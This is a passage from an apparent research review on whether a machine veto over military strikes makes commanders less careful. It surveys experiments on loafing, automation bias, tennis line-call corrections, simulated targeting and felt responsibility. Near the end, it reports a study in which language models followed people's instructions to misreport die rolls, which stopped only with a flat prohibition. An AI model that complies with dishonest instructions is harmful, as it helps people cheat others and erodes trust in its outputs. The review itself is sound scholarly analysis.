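The experiment closest to having a machine check first replaced the human partner with an industrial robot arm called Panda. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for damaged components, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and participants again sharpened small areas with the mouse. Some worked alone while the robot supposedly inspected other boards. The rest received boards that the robot had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects it had found. The researchers told them to look for defects the robot had missed and to remove any wrong marks.

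The robot held a webcam over the boards but did not analyse them. The researchers had chosen its marks in advance. Each of the four blocks of 80 images contained 24 defects. The robot marked all of them in the first three blocks and missed five in the last.

| | Alone | After the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average found, of the 5 defects the robot missed | 4.23 | 3.30 |
| Area of the boards searched | No significant difference | No significant difference |
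| Time spent searching | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Self-rated effort and responsibility | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People who worked after the robot thus found 22% fewer of these defects, although they appeared to search just as thoroughly. The researchers suggest that they were "looking but not seeing", moving the mouse over the boards without thinking much about what it revealed. The statistical support is modest, because the difference is significant on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the robot could only make people less attentive, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test.

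Even so, the robot helped much more than it harmed. It missed five of the 96 defects, and people then found 3.3 of those on average. If they left its correct marks in place, about 1.7 defects went undetected, or just under 2%. People working alone missed about 20% of all defects. If the people working with the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, about 0.8 defects would have gone undetected. Their inattention therefore roughly doubled the number of undetected defects, but it removed only a small part of the robot's benefit.

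Both groups in the experiment agreed that they felt responsible for the task, but one group missed more defects. In the chemical-plant experiment of 2016, people with a partner similarly made a quarter fewer checks but did not rate themselves as significantly less liable or less motivated. People can apparently become less vigilant without feeling measurably less responsible, so a drop in checking among commanders would not by itself be evidence of a moral buffer rather than inattention.

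The circuit-board study does not rule out moral buffering either. It measured responsibility with a single item after the task, and most people in both groups strongly agreed with it, which left little room to detect a difference. Being responsible for finding a scratch is also very different from being responsible for a death, because a missed scratch in the experiment could harm nobody and so left no guilt for a machine to relieve.

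As with the diagnostic aid described earlier, a log of what these inspectors looked at and for how long would have shown nothing wrong, and the difference was visible only because the experiment included planted errors.

### Hiding the other checker's verdict

If people check less because they can see that a partner has done the job well, hiding the partner's verdict should make them check more. Cymek and Manzey tested this in their 2022 study. They expected people to loaf in both positions even when neither could see the other's verdict, but they found no loafing in either position.

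Cymek repeated the test with the simulated mammograms and 60 people. Those working alone found an average of 3.6 of the nine targets in each block. In the pairs, people who searched first found 4.5, and people who searched second, without seeing any marks, found 4.1. These differences were not significant, but loafing would have led people in pairs to find fewer targets than those working alone, not more. Together, the pairs found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 65% expected if each person had searched as well as those working alone.

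It is unclear why people loafed at the chemical plant in 2016, when they could not see their partner's checks either. Neither having several tasks at once nor team evaluation can fully explain it, because Cymek and Manzey's participants also had three tasks, and the mammogram searchers were also told that only the pair's combined result would be evaluated. Perhaps the task itself made the difference. In 2016 the software never made a mistake, and anyone who clicked on both readings was sure to verify a diagnosis, so a second check added nothing to the first. The targets in the mammograms, however, were hard to see, and each searcher had good reason to think that the other would miss some.

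If that is right, commanders will loaf most on matters a machine can settle with certainty, such as whether the coordinates are on a list of hospitals. That will do little harm as long as the list is correct. They will loaf less on difficult questions such as proportionality, provided they know the machine does not assess those questions.

In a machine-first arrangement, a force could hide the machine's result until the commander had entered a decision. This would matter most in a busy targeting cell, because seeing the first person's verdicts greatly reduced the second person's checking when people had several tasks at once. When people had only mammograms to search, pairs did about equally well whether or not the second searcher could see the first's marks, finding 67% of the targets in the last block with marks passed on and 70% without. If the result is hidden, the commander can't use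 the machine's warning to decide where to look more closely, although a machine that can veto the strike will still act on that warning.

### Other experiments with machine partners

It is still unclear whether people loaf beside machines as they do beside people. In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls alongside a human or a robot, either working separately or filling a shared box. Participants filled as many bags and made as few mistakes in every condition, but reported the least effort when they shared the task with the robot. In the circuit-board experiment, reported effort stayed the same but performance fell, so self-reports were a poor guide to performance in both experiments. The gift-bag participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human partner, which according to Karau and Williams should have discouraged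 loafing.

More recent work on AI has produced mixed results. *Idle Minds* (2025) describes experiments in which the effect of an AI teammate on loafing depended on how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with a generative AI using three interface layouts. Participants with stronger preferences reported less loafing in the Roundtable layout than in the Peripheral and Breakout layouts, while their more flexible partners reported no difference. These results suggest that how designers present a machine can affect loafing, but holding a discussion is very different from checking a decision for errors.

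People may also have fewer social reasons to work hard when their partner is software. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) argues that leaving work to an AI is less awkward than leaving it to a colleague, because there is no relationship to protect, and cites evidence that people make less effort when an AI's predictions are confident. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people paired with an AI assigned themselves more responsibility than people paired with another human did. The figures from human pairs could therefore be too high or too low for pairs in which one checker is a machine.

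### Checking before someone else

Most of these experiments say little about a commander who decides first and faces a machine veto afterwards. Grouped by when the person checks, the main results are as follows:

| When the person checks | Task | Effect on that person's checking |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as a partner | Chemical plant, 2016 | A quarter fewer full checks |
| At the same time as a partner | Monitoring automation, 2018 | 25% fewer failures found, but no such drop with individual feedback |
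| After a partner, seeing the verdict | Chemical quality control | Much less checking |
| After a partner, seeing the verdict | Mammograms | No significant drop compared with people working alone |
| After a robot, seeing its marks | Circuit boards | 22% fewer of the robot's misses found |
| After a partner, not seeing the verdict | Chemical quality control, mammograms | No drop |
| Before a partner | Chemical quality control, mammograms, materials inspection | No drop |

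The last row is the most relevant to a veto, and its results are encouraging. In the materials inspection, which Cymek also describes, people who expected a second inspector to follow found as many flaws as people who worked alone. In the mammogram experiment where partners passed on their marks, people who went first searched about 17% longer than people who worked alone. That difference just missed statistical significance, but it suggests that people can be more careful when they expect someone to see their work.

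Unlike a commander with a machine key, however, these first checkers were followed by another person, and the mammogram searchers had no information about how reliable that person was. Second checkers checked less after seeing that their partner was nearly perfect. A commander would learn something similar about the machine from each mistake it blocked and from its reputation in the force. The obvious experiment is to tell people that a machine will check their decisions afterwards, and let them see over several weeks how often it catches their errors.

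### Line judges and a machine that can reverse them

Professional tennis has provided something close to that experiment. In 2006, tournaments began to let players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Officials make their calls without seeing the system's assessment, and a successful challenge publicly reverses the call. Some tournaments were already recording where balls landed with Hawk-Eye before players could challenge, so researchers can compare the officials' accuracy with and without the threat of correction.

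Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, made this comparison using 698 men's matches, 109 of them played before the change. Before the change, officials miscalled roughly 14% of balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. Afterwards the error rate was an estimated 1.1 percentage points lower. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error includes an increase of at most about half a point.

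The earlier effort model can predict a much larger deterioration. Hawk-Eye corrected only 34% of the balls wrongly called in and 22% of those wrongly called out, because players left many mistakes unchallenged. To cancel the benefit of these corrections, the officials' own error rate would have had to rise to at least 17%, and it clearly did not.

One likely reason for the improvement is that the correction was public. A line judge still suffers for a mistake that is reversed on a giant screen, just as the commander in the earlier example is penalised for approving a strike that the machine blocks. Almog and colleagues suggest that the prospect of public reversal may have made judges more careful. The improvement was largest in rallies, where the ball is slower and attention can make more difference.

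Loafing is also less attractive in tennis than in targeting. A line judge watches one line and must call the ball at once, so carelessness saves no time, whereas a commander who skips half a file can go on to the next one sooner. The researchers could not observe effort directly, and the tournaments did not adopt the system at random. The chance of correction was one in three, so the results do not show how people would behave if the machine caught almost everything.

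The officials made different kinds of errors, but not more errors overall. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Almog and colleagues think that officials were avoiding the reversal that causes more trouble. Reversing a wrong "in" call during a rally ends the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so if it is reversed, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point, and the players may argue. The shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges.

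Officials also changed their calls within a match. After a reversal, they became less likely to make the same kind of call on later close balls, and they reacted more strongly after a wrong "out" call. Baseball has used a similar system since the 2026 season, as *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) explains. The umpire judges each pitch first, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can then ask for a machine ruling that is shown publicly. Almog and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of that system that also found changes in umpires' close calls, one of them in response to challenges that came more from one side than the other.

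A machine veto is even more lopsided than the tennis system, because it can reverse an approval but never a refusal. If each blocked strike counts against the commander, he or she has a reason to refuse doubtful strikes, which would protect civilians but also stop some lawful attacks. If blocked strikes have no consequences and superiors complain about refusals, approving a doubtful strike and leaving the decision to the machine is safer for the commander's career. Commanders could become more or less willing to approve strikes while reading every file as carefully as before, so a force would need to count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.

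## Experiments with simulated strike and target decisions

Tasks involving gauges, circuit boards and tennis balls are poor substitutes for decisions that may kill people. In recent years, several teams have asked volunteers, some of them soldiers or officer cadets, to identify or kill simulated targets with a machine's help. In these experiments the machine gave information or advice and the person made the final decision, whereas a machine key gives no advice and makes the final decision itself.

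### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave a second opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether this opinion was right.

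People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a second opinion. When that opinion came from an AI, how often they changed their answers depended on their background in AI, measured by a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, novices distrust AI, people with a little experience trust it too much, and experts know when to check.

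The data fit that account but don't establish it. Switching to a right answer counted the same as switching to a wrong one, so a higher rate of switching doesn't necessarily mean more bias. The average background score was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so few people were near the top, and the 16% figure depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Many participants could also hardly do the task. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

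Commanders with a machine key would also gain a different kind of experience, because they would watch one particular machine for months. The survey measured general familiarity with AI, and participants received feedback only in the practice rounds, before any adviser appeared. In the cockpit experiments, people who watched a machine that seldom failed learned to monitor it less closely.

### West Point cadets and civilians

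In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to tell whether the AI was wrong.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
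|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The first pair of figures, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, are shares of all the rounds in the table, including those in which the advice was right. The second pair, 8.3% and 18.2%, are shares of only the rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and people's background and trust in AI. They are roughly twice as high because about half of the advice was wrong. The second pair is the better guide to how often wrong advice misleads someone, which is about one time in twelve for a cadet and more than one in six for a civilian.

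The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups showed a good deal of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. But only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so rejecting it in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting it about 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so the "rejections" seem to include everyone who already had the right answer and kept it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so such cases may make up most of the rejections. The two groups could therefore have similar figures and still differ a great deal in how often they reject correct advice that contradicts their first answer.

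Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. Neither factor had much effect on the public's rates. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets trust machines about as much as they should. They may be right, but a force would presumably test a machine key extensively before using it, and the officers who pay most attention to test records might then relax their vigilance the most.

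### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching is a likely reason for the cadets' lower bias, though they say they cannot prove it. All cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them the basics of AI. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), presented the effect of training as a finding, but the experiment did not vary anyone's training.

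The gap between the public and the cadets might also be due to when they took the test. The public took it in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many young people had seen chatbots make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. But people could have become warier even if the task had not become easier. The gap remained after adjusting for AI background, which partly answers this objection. However, the AI background score came from a short quiz and questions about which applications people had used, so it may not capture how suspicious they were of a machine's answers.

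The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets had all been admitted to West Point, a selective academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%. The adjusted figures account for skill, but not for other traits that lead people to apply to West Point and get in. A fairer test of the training would be to teach the AI material to a random half of a class before giving everyone the aircraft test.

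Even if training explains the difference, it may not help when a machine checks lethal decisions. In Skitka's flight experiments, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and the West Point experiment measured only commission errors.

### A robot that gave random advice

People followed a machine's advice much more often in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children,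 and the robot had told them it was fallible.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
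| Change in confidence when the robot agreed | Up 16 points | Up 16 points |
| Change in confidence when they kept their answer despite disagreement | Down 9 points | Down 8 points |

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly inclined to overtrust AI in life-or-death decisions. But participants could not look at the symbols again, received no feedback, and did not know that the robot was guessing. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers to match the robot's had been less confident than those who did not. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing an uncertain answer was reasonable given that belief, but the belief was wrong. In the earlier effort model, this is a case of overrating the machine.

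The robot's appearance and manner had little effect. Cummings expected people to defer to machines they see as agents, but online participants deferred almost as often to a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box (65% of the time) as to a talking humanoid (68%). How intelligent people thought the robot was mattered more.

The robot's agreement is the closest equivalent in these experiments to a machine check that lets a strike proceed. It carried no information, yet it raised people's confidence by 16 points out of 100. If a machine checks a strike first, a message that it has found no protected sites could have the same effect on a commander, who would then have less reason to open another file. The experiment could not test whether greater confidence reduces further checking, because participants had already seen all the images when the robot gave its opinion. Every participant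 also worked with a robot, so the experiment could not show whether expecting its opinion made people watch the images less closely.

Some of the harm in this experiment could not happen with a machine key, which can only veto a strike. When a participant had identified civilians and the robot called them enemies, the robot was in effect urging a strike. Participants deferred to the robot less in these cases than when they had identified enemies and it called them civilians, but they still often deferred.

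### Israeli military personnel

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found the opposite tendency in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026, abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was especially clear when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

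This comparison shows which source soldiers prefer, not how carefully they check either one. Suppose a soldier approves 90% of the strikes officers propose and 80% of those the system proposes. By this measure the soldier is averse to algorithms, but may have read none of the files properly. To measure vigilance, the researchers would need to include strikes they knew to be wrongful and count how many the soldiers approved. A reader commenting on the Schneier page suggested that people may also take more care when they know researchers are watching. That doubt applies to every experiment in this section.

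In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for high-level decisions. They trusted it more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left some control to humans and was subject to international oversight. A machine key, which can only prevent a killing, could meet all of these conditions. The survey measured attitudes, not how carefully officers check decisions, but it gives some reason to think officers would accept a veto more easily than a targeting system, and might therefore rely on it more.

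### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets play a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, 2024). In each of 12 short videos, a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

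Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, and that they may have ignored the labels because they were told the labels could be wrong. The warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Skitka's students had a similar warning and still relied on their aid. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the longer report on the experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations where people feel confident about what they can see. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Even the most precise one is consistent with the labels having changed the odds of a correct decision by about half.

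In one set of videos, cadets' accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger was carrying. If the researchers used an ordinary logit model, their coefficients imply that, in the sharper footage, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% when the stranger had a camera. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera, and correct labels did not measurably help. This is a good argument for a machine veto that stops the weapon from firing, because a gunner can ignore a label.

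### Advice about how many civilians may die

Most of these tasks involved recognising something, but commanders must also judge how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and a machine's advice can influence that judgment too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot and 21 with a person. At the end, each cadet chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians.

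Thirty of the cadets changed their choice, at almost the same rate with the robot adviser (49%) as with the human one (48%). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Some might have changed their minds only because they were asked to reconsider, and the experiment had no group that reconsidered without advice. Still, the results suggest that a machine that gives opinions on proportionality could shift commanders' own standards. MinAI avoids this risk because it leaves the weighing of harms to people.

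### From advice to a veto

The results vary widely, and one likely reason is that participants could check more for themselves in some studies than in others. In Holbrook's task they had only a fading memory to go on, and they deferred to the robot about 60% of the time or more. In the easier aircraft rounds participants could see the evidence briefly, and wrong advice misled them in 8% to 18% of cases. The Australian cadets watched the stranger on video, and the labels had no detectable effect. This explanation is tentative because the participants and instructions also differed. If it is right, commanders will rely on a machine key most for things they cannot see on their screens, such as whether a building has recently become a clinic.

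None of these experiments let the machine block a decision. They mostly measured commission errors, but the main danger with a machine key is omission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure omission errors, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice.

Their aircraft test could provide some relevant evidence with one small change. Participants gave a first answer before they saw any advice, but they all expected a second opinion. In the rounds without one, they learned only after answering that their team could not reach them. The researchers could instead tell a random half of the participants at the start that their first answer would be final, and tell the other half that software would stop them from firing on a friendly aircraft. If expecting a veto makes people careless, the second group's first answers should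 be less accurate. The West Point survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, so this would be a quick first test.

### The missing experiment

A fuller test would use realistic strike files and officers with targeting experience. Each file would contain a map, video, intelligence reports and an estimate of civilian harm, and officers would have to open each item separately. Before the experiment, a panel of experienced officers and military lawyers would study the files without time pressure and agree on which strikes were wrongful. These would include strikes on protected sites that the machine could recognise and on targets it could not, such as a family in an unmarked car.

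The researchers would divide the officers at random into three groups, all of which would judge the same files:

| Group | What officers know will happen after they approve a strike |
|---|---|
| Alone | The strike goes ahead |
| Machine key | Software can block the strike |
| Human reviewer | Another officer can block the strike |

The third group would show whether any loss of care comes from having a machine as the second checker or from having any second checker. Each officer should stay in one group, because some people in the cockpit experiments stayed less alert even after the machine was off.

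The researchers must score the officer's own decision, recorded before the machine or the reviewer acts. If they counted only the strikes that went ahead, they would miss the wrongful strikes that the officer approved but the machine or the reviewer stopped. For the break-even condition, they would estimate h from the first group's decisions, h′ from the second group's, and m by running the software on the wrongful strikes that the second group approved. They should also count refusals of lawful strikes, because an officer who refused every strike would score perfectly on wrongful strikes while blocking every lawful one.

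Wrongful strikes would have to be fairly rare in the experiment, since officers who find one in every third file will stay alert. Each group would need to make about 290 independent decisions on wrongful files to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of wrongful strikes stopped. If each officer judged ten wrongful files, and one officer's decisions were moderately similar to each other, about 55 officers per group would be enough. If one file in 20 were wrongful, each officer would judge 200 files in all, which would take ten hours at three minutes per file.

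Spreading those hours over several weeks would help, because the officers in the second group need time to learn how the machine behaves. They should hear about every strike it blocks, as they would in service, but not about the wrongful ones it lets through. The researchers could then compare the first week with the last. If the officers are as careful as the first group at the start but less careful by the end, a one-afternoon test would have missed the problem.

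## Do people feel less responsible when a machine takes part?

The experiments with simulated strikes mostly measured what people decided, not how responsible they felt. Cummings's moral buffer depends on that feeling. To test her argument, researchers have to find out whether a machine's involvement makes people feel less responsible, and whether people who feel less responsible check less. Most of the research so far addresses only the first question.

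### How researchers measure felt responsibility

The simplest method is to ask people after a task how responsible they felt for the outcome. This addresses the right question, but people may adjust their answers to look good or avoid blame.

A less direct method uses people's sense of time. When someone presses a key and a tone follows a fraction of a second later, the delay seems shorter if the person pressed the key on purpose than if something else moved their finger. Psychologists call this intentional binding and treat a shorter estimate of the delay as a sign of a stronger "sense of agency", the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Few participants know what their estimates are meant to measure, so they are unlikely to adjust them to protect their reputation.

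However, people can feel agency without feeling responsible, and vice versa. A sniper may feel in full control of a shot but think the officer who ordered it is responsible. A driver who skids on ice may feel responsible for having driven too fast, even while feeling no control over the car.

### Orders to hurt someone

*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) used both methods to study obedience. Volunteers worked in pairs, taking turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could press one key to earn a little money by harming the victim, or another to do no harm. Some victims lost money, and others received a painful electric shock. The shocks were real, unlike Milgram's. Sometimes agents chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter stood beside them and told them which key to press.

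| | Free choice | Under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated delay before the tone, first experiment | 370 ms | 437 ms |
| Estimated delay before the tone, second experiment | 366 ms | 425 ms |
| Felt responsibility, second experiment | 87% | 35% |

The estimates under orders were about as long as those for movements the agents had not made voluntarily. Caspar and colleagues concluded that people who say they were "only obeying orders" may be partly describing a real experience, not just making an excuse.

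These results do not transfer easily to a machine key, which never orders anyone to attack. Orders also lengthened the estimates regardless of whether the action hurt the victim, so the effect seems to reflect the experience of taking instructions in general rather than a feeling about having hurt someone.

### Doubts about the timing method

Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, repeated the experiment with 25 people in a brain scanner. Orders cut their responsibility ratings by 63% but barely changed their binding (73 ms for free choices, 74 ms under orders). Another 25 people did the task outside the scanner, and their binding fell slightly under orders, as expected, from 192 ms to 176 ms. The researchers suggest that orders had less force in the scanner because the experimenter was in another room. But responsibility ratings in the scanner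 still fell steeply, so the orders did affect how people saw their own part.

In the scanner, people whose ratings fell more under orders also tended to show a larger fall in binding, with a correlation of 0.38. Some other studies have found no correlation between the two measures.

Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that binding can occur when people merely watch actions in a virtual environment, so it does not require an intentional action. Being able to predict an effect may be enough to make it seem closer in time. These experiments reduced this problem by comparing conditions that differed only in who made the choice. But time estimates alone are still weak evidence of whether people feel less responsible, whether or not the estimates change. For a machine key, the ratings are the better guide despite their faults.

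### Giving orders to people and robots

In *Only giving orders*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. The volunteers' time estimates suggested that people had a reduced sense of agency both when they gave orders and when they received them. If the estimates are a fair guide, two people can carry out a harmful act together while each feels less in control of it than someone acting alone.

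In one of the two studies in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants decided whether to order a real shock, and either a human or a simple robot pressed the button. They earned five cents for each shock. In a third condition, they only passed on the experimenter's orders to a human. The ratings come from 38 to 40 people.

| Participant's role | Felt responsibility | Shocks in 60 rounds |
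|---|---|---|
| Decides, and a robot acts | 82% | 24.1 |
| Decides, and a human acts | 81% | 24.3 |
| Passes on the experimenter's orders to a human | 56% | 24.6 |

In this study, people felt as responsible when they commanded a robot as when they commanded a person. They felt much less responsible when somebody else had already made the decision. This is somewhat reassuring for a machine key, because a commander still decides whether to approve a strike. However, the robot always obeyed, whereas a machine key has a say in the decision. Participants also never pressed the shock button themselves, so the study could not test whether people feel less responsible when someone or something else carries out the act.

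*The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* describes some theorists' view that people can share an action without losing their personal sense of control. On this view, two people who move a table together gain a sense of joint control and keep their own. But each of them has to make an effort to help move the table, while a commander can approve a strike without reading the file.

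### Firing decisions with a machine's help

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, studied felt responsibility in a task much closer to a strike. They had 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. A radar display showed 100 groups of ten friendly soldiers and, in two thirds of the rounds, one enemy. If the cadet did not attack an enemy, five friendly soldiers would die. In the difficult rounds, attacking had a 10% to 50% chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 friendly soldiers.

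Each cadet did the task with three levels of help. At the lowest level, they could click on the enemy to mark the danger area. At the next, a coloured scale also showed the risk to friendly soldiers. At the highest, a system instead recommended whether to attack, based on which choice had the lower expected losses. After each set of rounds, cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 (none) to 100 (entire).

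The average rating was 84 with the least help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Both kinds of extra help lowered the ratings significantly, but the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was not significant. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the three averages are about 92, 86 and 79. The largest drop is about 13 points, a quarter of the 52-point drop under orders in the 2016 experiment. The cadets with the recommendation still felt mostly responsible.

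The risk scale gave no advice, so this experiment suggests that information alone may make people feel somewhat less responsible. A machine that clears a target before the commander decides also supplies information without giving orders, so it may have a similar effect. The experiment is weaker evidence about a machine that reports only after the decision.

A cadet could reasonably report having done less of the work when a computer did the calculation, so the lower ratings may not reflect a moral failing. Cadets also rated all the rounds together, including the easy ones with no enemy or no risk, so the ratings do not show separately how they felt about the decisions that could kill their own side.

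The time estimates did not change significantly with the level of help. Binding was also weaker in the morally difficult rounds (119 ms) than in the easy ones (about 146 ms), although Salatino and colleagues had expected it to be stronger because people should feel more involved in difficult moral decisions. Perhaps a hard decision makes people less able to judge short intervals, which would be another reason not to rely on this measure in complicated tasks.

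Results from civilians may not apply to officers either. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that military officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to spare someone. The measure was again indirect. But if officers feel less agency than civilians do when refusing an order, a commander whose superiors want a strike may find it harder to refuse than civilian experiments would suggest.

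### Delegating dishonesty to a machine

Machines can have a much larger effect on what people do than on how responsible they say they feel. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people watch ten die rolls and report the numbers. They earned one cent for each point reported, so lying paid. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them. The first experiment, with 597 people, gave these results:

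| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| Through a machine, with an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| Through a machine, by choosing the examples it learned from | About 50% |
| Through a machine, by setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves or explicitly asking for it. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The 15% therefore exaggerates how dishonest people were, but the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers.

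When people wrote instructions in ordinary language for the die game, they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked other people to. In a tax game, they asked machines to declare 83% of their income and humans 85%. Much of the danger therefore seems to come from vague delegation, which machines make easier.

Delegating an act to a machine is different from having the machine check it. In the die experiments, the machine made the false report, and the person could avoid asking for it outright. A commander with a machine key has to approve a particular strike, which the machine either stops or leaves alone. The experimental condition closest to the commander's situation is the one with explicit rules, where honesty still fell by about 20 percentage points, but even there the machine made the false report. Checking would become more like delegating if staff used the veto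 to try out doubtful targets, because they could say afterwards that they had only asked.

The research also included something like a veto. The team gave language models, all since superseded, various warnings against cheating. A flat prohibition added to the end of the user's request worked best, and it stopped the models from following many dishonest instructions. But the people who wrote those instructions did not expect a warning, so the experiment could not show whether people ask for more when they expect a machine to refuse anything improper.

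*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* did measure responsibility. Participants divided money with someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and those who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. This fits the idea of a moral buffer, but participants who wanted an excuse could choose to involve the AI. A commander would have no choice about having a machine key.

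### Who gets the blame

How responsible a commander feels may depend partly on whom others will blame if a strike goes wrong. If others will partly blame the machine, the commander's personal loss (L in the effort model) is lower.

Some evidence suggests that people may feel less responsible when a machine takes part. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, people could delegate a logic task either to another participant or to an algorithm that performed equally well. The results suggested that delegating to the algorithm made it easier to avoid punishment. In other studies, people judging traffic and medical cases often hold an AI about as responsible as a human driver, and divide responsibility between an autonomous medical system and the doctor who supervises it.

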